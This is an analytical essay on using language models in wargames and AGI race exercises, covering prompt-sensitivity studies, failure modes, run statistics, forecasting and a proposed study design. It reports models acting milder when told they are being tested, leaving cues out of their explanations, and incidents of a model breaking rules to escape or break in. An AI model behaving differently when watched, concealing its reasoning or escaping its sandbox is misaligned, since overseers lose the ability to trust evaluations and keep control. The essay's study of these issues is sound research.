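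Small changes in wording have large effects even outside a full game. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, from American, Chinese and other companies, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale of 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost, and collected 12,800 answers. In half the cases he added one sentence telling the model it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it, and every model was less willing when it was included.

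The factor that most affected the models' answers also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. The models gave less weight to success and public support, but the weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

The language of a prompt can greatly change what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on attacking a defenceless opponent. In contested cases, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. When the prompt was in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the figure was 37%. Five other models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language. A wargame organiser who had the Japanese team type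 in Japanese for realism might therefore mistake an effect of the language for evidence that Japan is peaceful.

These findings make it risky to rely on large numbers of runs. League and Dawson compare a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which is still there however often he weighs the steak. Suppose real cabinets would use force in 20% of a certain kind of crisis, and a model does so in 60%. Ten runs would give an estimate of roughly 60%, plus or minus 30 points. A thousand runs would narrow the margin to 3 points, but the estimate would still be about 40 points too high.

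### Comparisons with people

The obvious way to detect the models' biases is to compare their play with that of humans, but this work has not kept up with the models. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison is from 2024, and in September 2026 League and Dawson still listed such comparisons among the necessary next steps. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists a new Marine Corps tournament between service members and AI, but a tournament mainly shows who wins, and a model could beat every officer and still be a poor guide to what officers do.

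In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played a game about the Arctic against an AI-controlled Russia. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) concludes that a believable AI adversary needs a visible decision process and detailed strategic objectives. Future systems would also have to represent the country's leaders, institutions and strategic culture. People who play Russia often lack some of this knowledge too, but their colleagues can ask them to explain a move and often know the limits of their expertise.

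Margo Cohen points out that even well-informed officials know far less than a model does. A model playing a minister would therefore have to leave out what a real minister wouldn't know or would have forgotten, and nobody has measured what ministers forget. She also doubts that organisers could trust a model to keep a game's discussions confidential.

Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgment. League and Dawson reply that governments are likely to make more decisions with AI advice, so a wargame should study whoever or whatever takes part in the decision. Both sides agree that games between models are evidence about models. They disagree mainly about how soon these games will also be evidence about how governments behave.

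### Five ways an AI wargame can mislead

In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin and Riedl (2026) name five ways a wargame that relies on language models can fail. They worry most that a model can control both what a player attempts and what happens as a result.

They call the first decision laundering, in which a choice people have already made appears to be an impartial finding. Suppose a planner wants more missiles on a disputed border. He writes a prompt that tells Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, runs the game 1,000 times and reports that Red attacked in 900 of them. The number is accurate, but League and Dawson's few runs suggest that the instruction may have produced it. An official who later has to defend the decision can also say that the AI recommended the missiles.

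Adjudication opacity means that nobody can check why the umpire ruled as it did. If Red seizes a chip factory, a model acting as umpire might write a convincing paragraph about how the engineers fled without revealing why it chose that outcome. Chupilkin cites research showing that models can leave out of their explanations the cues that affected their answers, so asking the model for its reasons is of limited help. Human umpires are powerful too, but players can argue with them. The same problem arises in AI development, where models now grade other models, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes adapting wargamers' umpiring practices to such tests.

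In role collapse, a model stops behaving like the character in its prompt. Payne's game between two copies of GPT-5.2 seems to be an example. One copy was supposed to play a risk-tolerant leader with the stronger army, yet it never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. An analyst who did not know which model was playing might have concluded that the balance of forces was stable. Lamparth and colleagues described some discussions among simulated players as farcical, though they expected better models to reduce the problem.

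The fourth failure Matlin and Riedl describe is escalation through adjudication, in which the umpire makes a conflict worse than the players intended. Three of Payne's games ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Including accidents is reasonable, and Payne explains their effect clearly, but a reader who saw only the totals would think the models had chosen all-out war three times. A model acting as umpire could escalate a conflict in a similar way without anyone noticing. If it described a heightened alert as preparation for a strike, the other side would respond as if that were true.

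Failure of strategic imagination most undermines the hope that models will find what planners have missed. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation in the game. The model was probably repeating history instead of reasoning about the position. A model that repeats the best-known story will rarely provide the surprises that Schelling valued in an opponent, even if it is run 10,000 times.

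### The demand for a safety case

Matlin and Riedl conclude that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. They do not think ordinary benchmarks can supply the evidence. A good score on strategy questions, for example, would not reveal that a model becomes far more aggressive when a scenario has a deadline. A wargame can expose failures, but a successful one is not a safety case. For now, they think the proper use of open-ended wargames is to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions.

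The demand is stricter than anything wargamers ask of themselves. Nobody audited Dark Winter before Sam Nunn described it to Congress. League and Dawson argue that AI players should be compared with human players rather than with perfection, which seems fair for a single game. The main reason for a higher standard is scale, because a biased model produces thousands of consistent results, which look much more scientific than one game played badly by a dozen officials. Officials could also consult the same model in a real crisis, so an error might affect both the game and the decision it was meant to test.

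The demand for a full safety case seems too broad when a model only suggests ideas. If a model proposes that Red buy the chip factory instead of attacking it, a planner can judge the proposal without knowing anything about the model. The demand is most justified when the evidence is how often something happened or how an umpire ruled, because the reader then has to trust the model.

### Where models help

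Panda and Reddie think models are most useful for helping the people who run wargames. Designers spend weeks writing intelligence reports and preparing for questions from players, and the control team has to take in every team's orders between rounds. A model can draft much of this material, check whether an unusual move fits the logic of the scenario, or help a player think through how the adversary might respond. After the game, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when a team's stated reasons did not match its decision. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College uses models to create detailed scenarios for its students, drawing on the nineteenth-century tradition of free umpiring.

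Models can also search for scenarios and test rules. The organisers of a game could have a model play Red 500 times under draft rules and then read only the strangest 20 runs. A move that sinks the fleet in just one run is worth examining, even if the model's overall behaviour is nothing like a real commander's. If a swarm of speedboats wins every time, the designers can check whether they have found a weakness in the fleet or a mistake in the software. Joint Forces Command discovered such problems in 2002 during an exercise with 13,500 participants. Human players need to test the rules too, because the search misses any move the model would never produce.

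The strongest reason to use language models in wargames is to study the models themselves. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of American commanders in Europe feeding a model data on Russian troop movements and asking it for ways to deter an attack. If officers may use models this way, it matters that a deadline or one added sentence can change the answer. The findings would apply to the model the researchers tested, but companies replace or update their models every few months, so League and Dawson want to know whether any of these tendencies are common to language models in general.

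### When the game is about AI

In a wargame about AI, unlike one about Taiwan, a language model is an example of the game's subject as well as a tool that stands in for people. The same model could write the scenario, play both governments, play the rogue AI and decide who wins.

If an organiser ran RAND's Two Moonshots 1,000 times with models in every role, a high rate of aggressive recommendations might reflect how the models respond to deadlines and be weak evidence of how a president's advisers would respond. The scenario's twelve-month timetable for AGI resembles the deadlines that seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games.

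The rogue AI player's behaviour would be even harder to interpret. There are many stories and research papers about AI takeovers, and a model might re-enact one, just as the model playing France in League and Dawson's work re-enacted the invasion of Russia. But a scenario in which an AI might deceive its makers also looks a lot like a safety test, and Chupilkin's models became much milder when he told them that they were being tested. The first effect would make the AI player too dangerous and the second would make it too tame, and the organiser could not tell from the results how far they cancelled out.

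The umpire would have to decide whether the rogue AI persuades a minister, gets past its monitors or copies itself to another data centre. If the umpire is a model, its ruling depends on how its training material describes systems like itself, and on choices made by its developer, which has an interest in how dangerous such systems appear. An organiser can avoid this problem by leaving these decisions to people or written rules.

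Using a model as an adviser in the game is more promising, because ministers in a real AI crisis may well ask a model what to do. Its advice in a simulated crisis is therefore direct evidence about one part of the response. Researchers could give several models the facts of an incident like the one at OpenAI in September and ask whether to shut the system down. The escaped system would come from the adviser's own company in a random half of the runs and from a competitor in the other half. If the advice differed between the two halves, governments would have a good reason not to rely on one company's model in such a crisis.

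Cohen gives OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as a reason to keep models out of wargames, since a model that breaks the rules to finish its task is a poor player. Such behaviour would ruin a game about Taiwan, but in a game about loss of control, a model breaking out of the game's software would be the organisers' most important result. They would need to build that game inside a secure sandbox before starting.

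## What would make an AI assessment or game credible

An official who reads about a wargame can seldom repeat it, so she has to judge it by the organisers' methods. Matlin and Riedl would demand an auditable safety case for any game that language models play. Games and assessments by people need something less elaborate: enough runs, deliberately varied assumptions, judges who did not design the exercise, and dated statements that events can prove wrong. The analysts also need access to secret information on terms that leave them free to disagree with whoever supplied it. None of the AI games described so far meets all five requirements.

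### Enough runs

RAND ran Two Moonshots six times. Even if all six groups had recommended the same policy, that would not show that almost any group of advisers would do so. If only 61% of all possible groups would choose the policy, six independent groups would still all choose it about 5% of the time (0.61 to the sixth power), so 61% is the lower bound on the true frequency at the usual 95% confidence level. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times, which lowers the bound to 47%, so all four groups could choose a policy that most groups would reject.

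| Independent runs, all ending the same way | Lower bound on the outcome's true frequency |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

The same arithmetic applies to events that never happen in the games. In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns. If the choice came up in all 43 games, the true frequency of such delays could be as high as about 7%. No planner would ignore a 7% chance of a nuclear strike, yet 43 games without one would not rule out a chance that high.

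These bounds assume that the runs are independent, but the 43 games had three main facilitators, who traded lessons, and players from similar circles. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Treating each facilitator's games as a cluster makes *m* about 14. If ρ were 0.2, an invented figure, the 43 games would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the 7% bound would rise to about 22%.

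Comparing two versions of a game takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 70% of groups choosing some action, organisers need about 24 runs of each version. For a change from 50% to 75%, they need about 58 of each.

Repeated runs are hard to arrange because senior people have little time. RAND designed its two-hour format around this limit, so players need no preparation and a run can go ahead with ten of them. Even so, in RAND's report on Robot Insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put off looking for trends until they have enough runs of a scenario. A reader can quickly check for repeated runs by looking for counts. She can estimate the uncertainty of a finding reported as "five of the six groups" but not of one reported as "participants often."

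### Changing one premise

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than they themselves expected, both to show players that progress might surprise them and to keep the world's politics familiar. To the designers' chagrin, Gruetzemacher and colleagues write, the faster pace proved more accurate than the one they had expected, which was partly luck. Because all 43 games had fast progress, nobody can tell which of the recurring storylines depend on it. RAND's exercises have the same limitation, since they are set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world otherwise much like today's.

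The obvious test is to play the same game with AGI arriving over ten years instead of one, because strategists disagree about which pace is safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, uncertain period before AGI in which governments misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself is the danger, because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, players in the slow version should misread each other more often and be more willing to attack out of suspicion. Games can't settle which of them is right about real governments, but neither side currently has even this much evidence.

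A designer could also vary premises taken from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting. It traces most real disagreement among AGI forecasters to three questions: whether larger versions of today's systems will be enough, how fast AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly it will improve after it reaches human level. Giving each question two possible answers makes eight versions of a game. If organisers spread 48 runs evenly over the eight, they can still compare 24 runs against 24 for each question, because each run counts towards all three. They would learn little, however, about how the premises interact.

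Changing exactly one premise is hard because other conditions may change with it. If AGI takes ten years, the United States will have a different president by then, and China may have better chips. Designers have to decide whether to let those things change too, and should record their decision. If they publish the briefings for both versions, readers can see what differed and ask which findings held in both.

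### Keeping the designers away from the verdict

The three people who ran Intelligence Rising also designed it and supplied the evidence for the study. RAND's arrangement is better because it had dedicated notetakers and reviewers, but the reviewers were not fully separate from the game. According to Smith and colleagues, they were RAND analysts who had watched the Robot Insurgency runs and later picked out from the notes the judgments that had mattered most. The notetakers listened for the issues players raised, the capabilities they wanted and the plans they thought someone should write. They also recorded capabilities and plans that the discussion only implied would be useful. The notes would therefore probably list preparations even if a group thought preparation was pointless.

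One remedy is to have two people who don't know what the designers expect to find label the transcripts separately, and to report how often they agree beyond chance. Suppose each reads the same 100 recommendations and labels half of them aggressive, and their labels match on 80. Chance alone would produce about 50 matches, so they agreed on 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%. Organisers can check an umpire the same way, by sending a second umpire the record of the moves without the rulings. Finding suitable readers and umpires is hard for small teams, where the only people who know the rules well are usually the ones who wrote them.

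Playing China well is a separate problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that their players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies, though they caution that confidence may not mean accuracy. In their games the Chinese government took AI safety at least as seriously as the American government did. Chinese companies usually did what the state asked, while American companies often went behind their government's back. This could be accurate, or it could be a Westerner's idea of an orderly dictatorship. This portrayal also affected the researchers, who over the years became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy.

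People who have negotiated with Chinese ministries, worked in Chinese laboratories or spent a career reading Party documents would play China better than ordinary players would. But there are few of them, they disagree with one another, and Chinese citizens could get into trouble at home for taking part. Organisers could test whether specialists make a difference by mixing their moves with those of ordinary players, removing the names, and asking a separate panel of China experts to rate how plausible each move is. If the panel rates the two sets alike, the specialists added little. The Intelligence Rising team would also like other teams elsewhere in the world to write and run their own games.

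### Statements that can turn out wrong

It took 22 years to find out whether the 1988 commission on long-term strategy was right about China's economy. Premises about AI go out of date much faster. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress, with specialist forecasters doing worse than AI researchers. He included his own August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

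Some AI forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasters were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against 40.7%) and reasonably close on most other tests, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd reports that he and most others correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now. A wargame designer may therefore be able to use year-ahead forecasts of well-defined results, but should be wary of forecasts that are vaguer or look further ahead.

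Even careful forecasters, such as the members of the AI Futures Project, have to revise their dates for AI milestones every few months. The milestones vary, so the dates below are not strictly comparable.

| When | What the forecasters concluded |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would not give up even to keep its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
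| August 2026 | Dates moved slightly earlier, and the forecasters felt somewhat more confident |
| November 2026 | All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027 |

The February figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which includes a later note raising it to about 75%. The April and August entries come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

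In November, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this means AI alone had sped up progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. A game built on that model in August would have needed rewriting before Christmas. It might need rewriting again, because METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate.

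Sarma and colleagues explain that nobody can score forecasts of AGI because it has not happened, and that a forecaster who does well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. They advise governments to use forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, and to decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider. One of their examples is AI systems becoming able to complete, on their own, software projects lasting several weeks. Wargames and net assessments could likewise list their premises and the events that would invalidate them.

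An assessment or game should attach dates and probabilities to its premises. *AI 2027* did this better than most, but readers still misunderstood it. A note added in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the writers' single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a useful template. For each of five kinds of task, from playing video games to mathematics, it names one task that it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that it gives about a 20% chance.

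Such pairs are easy to score. The score is the average squared difference between each statement's probability and its outcome (1 if it came true, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If four of the five easier statements and one of the five harder ones come true, the score is 0.16, about what a forecaster with well-judged probabilities should expect. If all ten come true, the score is 0.34, which is worse than always saying 50%, and the forecaster has learned that progress is faster than she thought. The main obstacle is that organisers are reluctant to be publicly wrong. Readers can check whether a report contains any statement that they could look up in a year and find false.

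### Access without dependence

The best evidence about the pace of AI is inside the companies, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can see some of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

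In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this because METR had kept the right to reveal that something was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The assessment also lists which evidence METR could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

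A public disagreement like this is good evidence that METR was not simply repeating what its host wanted. But it doesn't let anyone else check the estimate, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single reason for their November revision. A designer who now sets AGI in 2027 is therefore relying, through their forecast and METR's report, on one company's data, which she cannot see.

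Government offices can have access to intelligence as well as company data, and the US government now asks them for comparisons, though it divides the work among agencies. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary assigned CAISI to assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition. Under the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are to keep updating joint "AI net assessments" of how far American and rival security establishments have adopted AI. The Pentagon had closed its Office of Net Assessment four months earlier.

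In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, including AGI and its use by adversaries, and to report in early 2027. This is closer to the subject of the games than the plan's assessments, which cover adoption by security agencies and so only one part of the balance. But the committee is about military policy and CAISI tests models, so nobody has clear responsibility for combining the work into one assessment. CAISI also belongs to the department that runs the chip export controls, so it has an awkward interest in whether the controls appear to work.

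In 2021, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced an Office of Net Assessment and Challenge to combine assessment, wargaming and red-teaming close to the Defence Secretary. That closeness helps such an office get information and attention, but it also makes the office depend on the minister's continued interest, as Marshall's supporters learned.

Think tanks are freer to publish, but they have access to less information. Sarma and colleagues, for example, used no classified or proprietary material. Smith and colleagues name the donors behind RAND's AGI work, including Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom fund work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that its donors have no influence over findings, and there is no sign that they did. But donors can still affect what people study. A foundation worried about rogue AI is more likely to fund Robot Insurgency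 than a game in which AI proves disappointing.

AI companies know the most and have the strongest interest in what an assessment concludes. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score on the test. Todd and Epoch AI both use FrontierMath to judge forecasts. Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own review is not entirely independent, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft. They checked the draft closely and found no consistent slant, but remained alert to blind spots that the models might share.

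An assessor probably can't have both complete independence and good access, so the terms of access matter. METR's terms are a reasonable minimum: no fee, the right to disagree in public and the right to disclose that something is missing. A second reader with a security clearance or a confidentiality agreement could also see the removed evidence and state publicly whether the conclusion follows from it. No single funder should pay for most of a study. Marshall's critics had good reason to ask about a think tank that reportedly got 40% of its budget from his office.

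### Do race games feed the race?

Even someone who accepts all of this could object to publishing the results. Sarma and colleagues explain that forecasts can help to bring about what they predict, because optimistic ones attract money and talent. Gordon Moore said much the same of his own law about computer chips, which became a target that firms were afraid to miss. A game in which China starts a $200 billion AGI programme might similarly influence officials through fear. A reader in Beijing could reasonably take it as a sign of what Washington is preparing for.

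A flawed assessment or game could do worse than waste money. In the collection with Kreps and Brundage, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Brundage adds that a government that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may feel it has to strike first. In Two Moonshots, the players who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage were willing to take more risks with China, and a vivid game could spread that belief. Bill Clinton's reaction to a novel about biological terrorism suggests that vivid stories can influence presidents too.

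The usual reply is that the race would go on without the games, and that games can show people the harm it could do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) comes from RAND, like Two Moonshots. It treats a headlong race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage, as a serious danger to the United States. It recommends making the US AI industry more resilient to help deter conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became much more worried about a race, and about war, after years of running their game. Lifland and colleagues used their new, earlier dates to call for a pause.

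All of these people were already thinking hard about the dangers of AI, so their reactions are weak evidence of what an ordinary official would take away. Researchers can measure the effect on audiences. Organisers could ask players before the game, just afterwards and a month later how long they expect an AI lead to last. They could also give one group of congressional staff a dramatic account of a single run and another group a comparison of two versions, and see which group becomes keener on racing.

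Until somebody does this, the objection seems strong against publicising one frightening story but fairly weak against publishing a comparison. A finding such as "Advisers who expected the lead to last were twice as likely to recommend sabotage" is harder to turn into a slogan, and it gives both governments a reason to check that belief.

### A model study

A study along these lines would cost less than its length suggests. It would test only whether believing that the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead makes a president's advisers more likely to recommend damaging the rival's AI programme.

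The organisers randomly assign each group one of four versions of the intelligence briefing. The versions differ in whether AGI is one year away or ten, and in whether the leader's advantage will probably last for decades or will vanish within about a year.

Each Blue team has six people playing the president's advisers, at least half of them current or former officials, and plays only one game. Each Red team has three China specialists, who make their own decisions in secret and can offer a deal, steal a model or threaten Taiwan without asking the organisers. Twelve Red teams each play four games, one of each version in random order, so differences between Red teams largely cancel out when the versions are compared.

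The study has 48 games, 12 of each version. Every comparison has 24 games on each side, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a 40-percentage-point difference but is too few to detect a small one reliably. The study needs 288 Blue players and 36 specialists, probably less than half as many people as RAND's first 52 games involved. At six games a week, it takes eight weeks. A longer schedule would be easier on everyone, but the premises might be out of date before the last game.

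**Umpires and coders.** Four umpires who had no part in the design each run 12 games, three of each version, using written rules. A second umpire also rules on a sample of their decisions. Before the first game, the organisers publish a definition of damaging the rival: covert sabotage, cyberattack or military action against its laboratories, data centres or chip factories. Two coders apply this definition to transcripts with every mention of the briefing removed.

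Suppose 16 of the 24 groups that expected a lasting lead recommend such an attack, and 7 of the 24 other groups do. The difference is about 38 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from about 11 to 64. The organisers could then report that the belief made players like these more aggressive, but they could not estimate how likely a real president is to order an attack.

The designers of a credible study would publish ten premises with dates, five they think 80% likely and five they think 20% likely. One of the likely ones might be that the best Chinese model will trail the best American one by between four and fourteen months on 30 June 2027, by Epoch AI's measure. One of the unlikely ones might be that a leading company will have replaced most of its human researchers by then. An outsider would score all ten. The designers would also state in advance which premises would cancel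 the study if they failed, as might happen if China took the lead.

A credible assessment or game would have at least three funders, including one with no record of concern about AI risk, and none would pay more than 40% of the cost. The public version would use only public information, though a company or an intelligence agency could show the designers more, on METR's terms. Readers with security clearances would compare the briefings with the classified evidence. They would be allowed to say publicly that a premise looks wrong, even if they couldn't say why.

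White House staff, allied governments, researchers in China and AI companies receive the results on the same day, along with the rules, both sets of briefings and the anonymised transcripts. Chinese researchers can then run the same game with Chinese officials as the advisers and Americans as the rival. If those advisers also turn to sabotage when they expect the other side's lead to last, each government will have a reason to find out how long a lead in AI lasts and to tell the other.
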